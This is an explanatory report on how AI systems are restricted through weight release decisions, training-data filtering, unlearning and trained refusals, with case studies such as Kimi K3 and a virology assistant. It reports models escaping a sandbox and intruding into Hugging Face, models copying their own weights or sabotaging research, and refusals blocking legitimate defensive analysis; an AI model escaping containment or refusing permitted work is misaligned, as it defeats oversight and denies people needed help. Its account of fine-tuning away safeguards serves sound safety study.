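# Open-weight release, data restrictions and behavioural restrictions on AI systems: how each works and how they interact

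## The three places where an AI system can be restricted

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, such as summarising a document, writing software or answering questions about biology. The companies that build them, the businesses that use them and the governments that regulate them all set limits on them in three places. A developer decides whether outsiders may download the trained model or only use it through a service. A data restriction limits what the system may learn from in training or look up in use. A behavioural restriction limits what the system may say or do once it is in use. A choice in one place often changes what the other two can achieve.

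### From training data to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI system into six stages, which in practice overlap and repeat. Developers first collect a very large number of examples from across the internet, delete duplicates, standardise formats and sometimes remove material that is harmful, private or under copyright. This is the earliest stage at which data can be restricted. The owner of a newspaper archive or a medical database can also refuse to supply it, or supply it under a licence, and a legislature can forbid certain uses.

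Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. The network produces an output, such as a guess at the next word of a sentence, and a training algorithm compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, across billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, whose weights determine what it outputs for any given input. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards. A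 developer can more easily add missing knowledge later, through more training.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The developer may show the model examples of good answers, or let it produce answers and reward the ones that human reviewers prefer. This turns a base model, which only continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The developer can also train the model to decline certain requests, and these refusals are behavioural restrictions stored in the weights. Fine-tuning can add knowledge too, as when a hospital trains a general model on radiological images. It takes much less computing power than pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

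A model is one part of an AI product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. One common addition is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents from a search engine or a database for the model to read while it answers. This does not change the model's weights. Tools are other programs that the model can operate, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision is an AI agent. Whoever assembles the system decides which databases it may search and which tools it may use. They can also add safeguard classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them.

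The next place to restrict a system is at release. Users can reach a hosted model only through a service, whose provider keeps the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. There are several degrees of release between these two. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, close accounts and replace the model. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, the company cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public and have been downloaded more than three million times a month.

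The table sets out who can impose a restriction at each point on this path, and whether anyone can change it afterwards.

| Point on the path | What the restriction covers | Who can impose it | Can it change later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Which texts, images and records enter training | Developer, data owner, regulator | The developer can add knowledge with more training, but removing it is difficult |
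| Fine-tuning | Which requests the model declines | Developer, or anyone else who holds the weights | Yes, by whoever holds the weights |
| Connecting documents and tools | What the system may look up and operate | Developer, hosting company, business customer, owner of the database | Yes, at any time, by whoever runs the system |
| Running the service | Who has an account, and which requests and answers pass | Hosting company, business customer, regulator | Yes, for as long as users depend on the service |
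| Releasing the model | Who may hold the weights | Developer, regulator | Publication can come later, but nobody can recall published weights |

Regulators mostly act by placing duties on the other parties. Business customers can add restrictions but cannot lift those that the provider enforces. For example, a retailer that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model can confine it to questions about orders and returns. When a hosting company offers an open-weight model as a service, its filters apply to its own customers but not to people who run a downloaded copy.

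### Open weights and open source

Developers and journalists often describe open-weight models as "open source", but the term implies more than released weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a full description of it is enough, provided that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system from all the information supplied.

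Most publicly available models do not meet this definition. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which came with restrictive licence conditions and without the training code. This matters particularly for data restrictions, because the definition requires developers to disclose how they processed and filtered their training data. Someone who has only the weights can run, test and fine-tune the model, but has to rely on the developer's account of what was left out of the training data.

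### Access, knowledge and willingness

In a simple model, an AI system can contribute to a harmful result only if someone has access to it, it has the relevant knowledge, and it acts on the request instead of refusing. Each restriction targets one of these conditions. Withholding the weights lets a provider control access, data restrictions remove knowledge, and behavioural restrictions make the system refuse such requests.

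Security specialists reason about people in much the same way. Britain's National Protective Security Authority says that insiders need capability, opportunity and motivation to act maliciously. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this scheme to AI systems.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) divides safeguards into two groups rather than three. Developers "gate" a capability when they keep users from reaching it, through trained refusals, monitoring or verified accounts. They "shape" a capability when they keep the model from having it, by curating the training data or erasing knowledge afterwards. This division works well enough for a hosted model, but it groups trained refusals with account checks, and the two behave differently once the weights are public. A trained refusal is part of the weights,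 so anyone who has them can try to train it away, while an account check runs only on the provider's servers. Treating access and willingness as separate conditions makes this difference clear. Weights can also be stolen, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes protection against theft among its safeguards because an attacker with the weights may be able to get round many of the others.

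All three conditions have to hold together, so completely removing any one of them would be enough. Restrictions seldom remove a condition completely, and a missing condition can return by another route. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model without certain hazardous knowledge can still use it when a retrieval system or another tool supplies it. A user can also paste it into the conversation.

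A limitation of the three-condition model is that it covers only the AI system. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the damage depends partly on how well hospitals and public authorities respond. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, include more of these factors. They assess a release by the environment in which people will deploy the model, the people or faults that might cause harm, the capabilities the model provides and society's capacity to withstand the result. Their framework is better suited to judging the total risk of a release, while the three conditions have the narrower purpose of showing what a given restriction on the system takes away.

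### The harms at stake

The three conditions most directly describe deliberate misuse, in which a person intends harm and wants the system's help with, for example, a fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon.

Unlawful use of other people's data fits this framework less neatly. A company may infringe copyright or break privacy law when it copies material for training, before anyone uses the system, and having the system refuse requests later does not undo any such violation. A separate violation may follow if the system reproduces a protected text or a personal record for a user. Access, knowledge and willingness all matter again then, though the user may have no bad intentions.

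A model can also take harmful actions that no human prompted. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers such cases, including sabotaging research and copying its own weights out of the company. It separates them from ordinary bugs, in which the model is not pursuing a goal at odds with its developer's intentions. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, a behavioural restriction meant to contain them in a closed computing environment, and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of AI models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes the intrusion as inadvertent. With harm of this kind, there may be no malicious request to refuse, and the access that matters is the system's own access to tools and networks.

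### A virology assistant

Dual-use knowledge has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses, and virology contains a lot of it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but it could also help someone alter a virus to evade the immune system. The wording is the same in both cases, so a system that examines only the wording cannot tell them apart, and anything users say about themselves may be false. Wybitul proposes checking who is asking, with proof of identity required for moderately sensitive material and a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive.

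Suppose a company builds a virology assistant on a general-purpose model and offers it to the public through an ordinary chat application and to a laboratory whose identity, purpose and safety procedures the company has vetted. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio proposes that a model should answer questions about harmless biology for everyone, answer questions about dual-use research only for verified researchers, and refuse a narrow set of the most dangerous questions whoever asks. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), recommends that developers also exclude the topics in that narrow set from training data.

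Arrangements of this sort already exist. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for access to the company's main models for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants must show who they are, describe their research and undertake to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend their access at its sole discretion. The company has a commercial as well as a scientific reason to make exceptions, because its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, as its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar tiered system for specialised biological AI tools rather than general chatbots, with criteria for deciding which users are legitimate.

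The company behind the virology assistant could restrict it in any of the three places, and the effects on the laboratory and the public depend on which it chooses. Removing the most dangerous papers from the training data affects both groups equally. The laboratory may have a good reason to want that material and would need another source, perhaps a private library that the assistant searches only for verified accounts. Trained refusals and filters let the company answer the laboratory while refusing the public, as long as the account check works and nobody finds a wording that gets past the refusal. Publishing the weights would let the laboratory run the assistant on its own machines and keep its unpublished virus sequences private. But everyone else could run it too, and the company could not tell the laboratory from other users.

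## Publishing or withholding the weights

The company behind the virology assistant can choose among several degrees of release. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, described release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models whose weights, code and data anyone can download. Staged release and several kinds of access through a service lie in between. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. Each step towards publication leaves the developer less able to see how the model is used, change it or withdraw it.

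### Degrees of release

| Degree of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still see | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | All use | Everything |
| Hosted access | Answers | Accounts, requests and answers | The model, its filters and any account |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Answers from a version trained on the customer's own data | Accounts, requests, answers and the customer's training data | The model, its filters, any account and the customer's version |
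| Split deployment | Part of the weights | When and how much each user runs the model | The part on its own servers, without which the model does not work |
| Gated download | All the weights, after an application or acceptance of terms | Who obtained them from the developer | Future downloads |
| Open download | All the weights | Roughly how often people download them | Its own download page and later versions |

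Most commercial models are hosted, and customers reach them through an application or an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the new weights stay there. The provider can inspect the examples and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. This control is imperfect, since in several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers tampered with models through such services.

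Split deployment is mainly a research proposal. The layers of a neural network run one after another, so a developer could publish the early layers and keep the later ones. The user's computer would run the early layers and send the resulting numbers to the developer's server, which would run the rest. The virology laboratory would not have to send its questions as text, though the numbers might still reveal a good deal about them. The laboratory would need the developer's server for every answer. A skilled user could try to train a substitute for the missing layers.

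A gated download lets the developer choose who receives the weights but not what recipients do with them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a public forum. A licence can forbid redistribution, which gives the developer a legal claim against a company it can identify but little protection against an anonymous user.

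A developer can also widen access in stages. Casper and colleagues point out that offering partial access first lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and revise its safeguards or plans before it publishes any weights.

### Why publication cannot be undone

OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update of GPT-4o because every request went to computers it ran. Each download of gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, creates another copy that runs without contacting OpenAI. The company could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

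Repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Products that other companies have built on the model keep its flaws until those companies act, and the developer may not learn that something needs fixing. Nobody can monitor all the copies centrally, and it is hard to establish who is responsible for a harm when a model has been modified several times in different countries.

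Some users want this permanence. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says one benefit of open models is that no provider can change or discontinue them. A laboratory could repeat an analysis years later with exactly the same model, whereas a hosted service may have changed or withdrawn its model by then.

A company can publish withheld weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. The decision to publish therefore has to rest on what the company learned beforehand, and testing gives only limited reassurance. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe.

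### The release of Kimi K3

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights for download eleven days later, meeting its promised deadline of 27 July. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the model ranked first on a public leaderboard for web-interface programming, and its launch added to a fall in technology shares. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that three days after the launch, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions.

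Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on the promised day. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports 2.8 trillion weights. The largest earlier open model that Fortune (2026) mentions, DeepSeek V4, has 1.6 trillion. Publishing the weights let companies with spare chips serve the customers Moonshot could not. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering the model that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's price.

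The download is 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people will use K3 through a hosting company. The host can filter requests and close accounts much as Moonshot can, but users can switch to a host with fewer restrictions, and an organisation with suitable servers does not need a host. Moonshot kept some commercial control through the licence. Willison explains that a business selling access to models must make a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months.

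### How far open models trail hosted ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's test score and find the date on which a hosted model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

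Other recent estimates are broadly similar. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report puts the lag at two to five months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for January to May 2026. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* gives a longer lag, less than a year in its text and about a year in a chart of data from 2025. Epoch AI supplied the data for that chart, but its own estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

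Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. The private figure could be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one private test, which may have helped its hosted models.

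The gap also varies with the ability tested. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on computer security. On 70 short tasks, it matched hosted models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a hosted model that was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on security, but about six months behind overall. Epoch AI instead found a larger gap on security than in general, so it is not clear whether open models are relatively strong at security.

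A lag in months gives little information about what the weaker model cannot do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are 4.4 months behind the best hosted models, based on the length of the tasks that each can complete, measured by how long they take people. At the recent rate of progress, this means that the best hosted models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

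The measurements suggest that open models usually gain an ability within three to seven months of the best public hosted models, or somewhat longer if the private tests are the better guide. AISI warns against assuming that this will continue. Two hosted models made unusually large advances in computer security in April 2026, and AISI's results do not show how quickly open models will match them. All these comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally.

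### Marginal risk

If similar models are already available, publishing one more may change little. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step procedure for assessing this risk. The company behind the virology assistant could apply it before publishing its weights.

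1. Identify the threat. The company might consider a person with some university biology and a modest budget who wants to alter a known virus so that it evades immunity. Zhang argues that developers too often leave such a person undefined, and proposes describing their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the release. This person can already use textbooks, journals, search engines and other models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison.
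3. Take account of existing defences. Companies that manufacture DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health authorities can detect outbreaks and stockpile medicines.
4. Find evidence of what the release would add. Researchers could give one group the internet and existing open models, and a second group the same tools plus the assistant with its refusals removed. They would then compare how well each group completes harmless tasks that require similar skills.
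5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. A software company can sometimes correct a flaw within days, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The test tasks may not resemble real laboratory work, for example, or another company may be about to publish a better model.

The estimated marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends heavily on which existing models the company compares it with. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model and about the same as the then-leading open models. The similar scores of other open models suggest that the marginal risk was small. The comparison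 with the hosted model is less reassuring, because OpenAI can monitor that model's users and close their accounts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that publication could add some new biological capability. OpenAI published the model after they also reported that versions they had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that many small increases in risk can add up. Suppose that regulators allow any release that raises the risk by no more than 5 per cent over the level just before it. If the original risk is R, n such releases can raise it to R × 1.05ⁿ. After 15 releases, the risk could more than double even if every developer followed the rule.

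Regulators could prevent this by comparing every release with what was available on the same fixed date, or by limiting the total risk. But then they might ban a model that adds nothing to what a competitor has already published, which would reduce the risk very little. The marginal comparison is a reasonable guide for one company that takes its competitors' decisions as given, but a poor one for a government that could influence all of them, because each release helps justify the next.

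### Theft and distillation

Withholding the weights works only if the developer can keep them secret. A trained model is a set of files, and even one as large as Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and expect that securing the hardware supply chain and the buildings would take years. A thief would obtain a model that is, on average, more capable than the open ones. The thief might also keep it secret, and then defenders and independent researchers would not get the benefits of publication.

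Distillation carries over some of a model's abilities without copying any of its weights. A company opens accounts with a hosted service, sends it many questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can then publish the new model's weights. The original model's provider can look for suspicious use and close accounts, but it cannot stop answering questions without giving up its business.

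Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that distillation cannot bring Chinese developers level with American ones but can bring them "within a few months". The measured gap is consistent with this, but it does not show how much distillation contributed, because Chinese developers also do their own research. Amodei's statement does not separate the effects of the two.

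Withholding weights is therefore more reliable at delaying the spread of an ability than at preventing it. The delay can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 also started a political argument. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, while Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight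 AI ban*.

The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. In response, they propose giving defenders equally capable models. They describe distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want targeted laws against its unlawful use rather than broad restrictions.

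Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States, and for that it makes no difference whether the weights are public. He made three proposals:

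- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or hosted, should have to pass safety tests before release.

Only the testing proposal bears directly on whether a developer should publish. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective. A rule for American developers, for example, would not have covered K3. Both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to protect that business. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power.

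There is strong evidence that open models give researchers more access. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities can study the inside of one only if someone else publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues note that independent researchers did safety work on DeepSeek R1 after its release, and AISI's own Model Transparency team relies on open weights for some of its research. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Models well behind the best offer many of the same benefits and carry less risk. Attackers may also use an open model to find weaknesses that a similar hosted model shares.

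Open-weight models can cost much less to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the two older hosted models it used for comparison. But open weights do not guarantee competition between hosts. Most of the first companies to offer K3 charged the same as Moonshot, and K3's licence requires larger hosts to negotiate with Moonshot first.

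The most disputed question is whether publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. The best-known example of a benefit to defenders is the July intrusion into Hugging Face. Brookings reports that when the company investigated, the hosted Claude models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. The company used GLM-5.2 for the analysis instead. This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing weights, because Anthropic could also have solved the problem by giving verified investigators a less restricted version.

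There is also evidence that open weights help attackers. When programmers fix a security flaw in Firefox, the fix becomes public before all users have received the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could work back from such fixes to the flaw and write a working attack for about $1,000 per Firefox release. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

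Amodei doubts the signatories' claim most strongly for biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years at best. The examples from computer security cannot settle that question, because software companies can patch millions of machines at once and health authorities cannot vaccinate people that way.

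## Filtering training data and removing knowledge afterwards

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses it, but it can still influence what the model knows before release. In data filtering, the developer removes selected material before the model learns from it. In unlearning, the developer changes a finished model so that it no longer shows knowledge it has acquired. Unlearning is quicker to try. Casper and colleagues point out that a mistake in filtering may only be discovered at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again. In most experiments on language models, though, filtering has withstood more tampering than unlearning.

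### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. The researchers, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, wanted models without the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote on topics such as dual-use virology and bioterrorism. The questions are harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

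Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, so examining each one closely would be expensive. The team's filter therefore works in two stages.

1. A program searches every document for terms on a keyword list, which the researchers compiled with a language model from 24,453 scientific documents on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92 per cent pass in this way.
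2. A classifier examines the rest. It is a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents, and it estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. The developer leaves out every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

For example, a newspaper article about food poisoning might contain two of the listed terms, but the classifier could still let it through. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

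Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a mix with more instructional and specialist material. The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter discarded every document that the keyword list flagged, removing 8.42 per cent of documents in the first part and 9.36 per cent in the last. The weak filter did the same in the first part but sent flagged documents in the last part to the classifier, which reduced the share of documents removed there to 4.96 per cent. Both filters therefore relied on keywords alone for most of the training data and removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

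Someone who always picks the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder test, in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but still above chance. The researchers found no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading in the filtered models.

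To imitate an attacker, the team then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents from which it had drawn the keywords. The longest run covered 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after processing a batch of text. Even after that run, the filtered models did not match the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also did not restore the missing knowledge. This matters because companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

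### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents can remove too much or too little. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted the occasional French sentence. Removing only French documents would have missed those sentences, and removing every page with some French in it would have lost a lot of English. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens.

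Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. It could then count "virus" as medical in an article on influenza but not in one on computer security. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of dealing with the medical tokens:

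- In loss masking, the model still reads the medical words, but the training algorithm ignores how well it predicted them. The passage stays coherent. The model may nevertheless learn something about the medical words, because it uses them to predict what comes next.
- In token removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical word, and the algorithm ignores the model's predictions there too. The model never sees the words, but it has to learn from text with gaps in it.

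To express how much a filter has set a model back, Rathi and Radford calculate an effective compute slowdown. They start from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text. Larger models trained with more computing power have a lower loss, and on logarithmic scales the relationship is close to a straight line. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size, and plot their loss on medical articles against the computing power used.
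2. Train a filtered model with computing power C, and measure its loss L on the same articles.
3. Find on the plot the computing power C₀(L) with which an unfiltered model would reach the loss L. The slowdown is C ÷ C₀(L).

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the model with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. But the smallest model in the series used about 1/900 of the computing power of the largest, if the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained, so it is safer to read it as "thousands".

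The slowdown also does not measure how hard it is to put the knowledge back, because an attacker would fine-tune the model on medical text alone, which is far quicker than repeating the whole of pretraining.

Rathi and Radford also tested their filtered models with questions. The models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and about the same on other subjects. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Labelling errors weakened the filter considerably, and even a small increase in the error rate made a difference. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes more medical text but also more non-medical text.

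### Unlearning, and why further training reverses it

Unlearning methods start from a finished model and a set of texts on the unwanted subject. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts those texts worse. Other methods change the activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes a text. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the activations for unwanted texts towards a random pattern and keeps those for other texts close to their original values. Circuit breaking also preserves the activations for harmless texts, but it trains small additions to several layers so that the activations for harmful texts no longer resemble the original ones and later layers can't use them.

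All of these methods can make a model appear to lack knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, circuit breaking suppressed the biological knowledge slightly better than filtering did, but it withstood further training less well. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model only on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Those articles could not have taught the model the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

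The usual explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, adding what one group of researchers, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, called a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. Pretraining builds knowledge from billions of tokens of text, and brief unlearning changes the weights just enough to disrupt the output. An attacker only has to reverse those changes, but would have to teach a filtered model the subject. Rathi and Radford's experiments fit this account. Their model treated with RMU began with a much higher medical loss than the filtered ones, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning started.

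Developers of unlearning methods often report that their models resist thousands of fine-tuning examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams test the same methods, the knowledge usually comes back within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and the best methods last for several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best of these unlearning methods.

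Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They counted the medical tokens each of their largest models needed to match an unfiltered one. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as many as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. The benefit of filtering thus depends a good deal on how thoroughly the developer filters and on what the attacker is trying to recover.

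A developer might also try to teach the model falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their biology documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed these into the last part of training. The false documents hardly slowed the attack. The filtered models sometimes scored better on the biology questions, perhaps because they still learned from the false documents what a biology answer looks like.

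### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Unlearning may work better during training than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of their training data and trained the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. This repeatedly removed whatever medical knowledge the model had picked up from the remaining text.

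The researchers then fine-tuned their models on medical articles until each predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, the model trained with document filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Token filtering raised this to 230,000, and adding RMU to document filtering raised it to 150,000. Suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as document filtering alone. This advantage was 3 times in the smallest model and grew with model size. Suppression barely worsened general text prediction, and it removed less biology knowledge than token filtering did.

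Two million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data, and an attacker could process them in minutes. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past that point, the suppressed model's results on medical questions eventually matched those of the token-filtered model, but were still worse than those of the document-filtered model.

These numbers differ greatly from the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mainly because the tests were different. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and common vocabulary, which may take only a novel's worth of text. Answering questions about virology requires particular facts, each of which must appear somewhere in the training data. Comparing methods within one study is therefore more informative than comparing token counts across studies.

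### Where filtering works less well

Filtering has done little to prevent toxic language. Two other research groups removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data. Even after safety training, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on that text. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because toxicity is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge. A model can produce an insult without any specialised facts, and it may need examples of insults in its training data to recognise and avoid them. Instructions for culturing a virus, by contrast, depend on precise details that appear in only a few documents.

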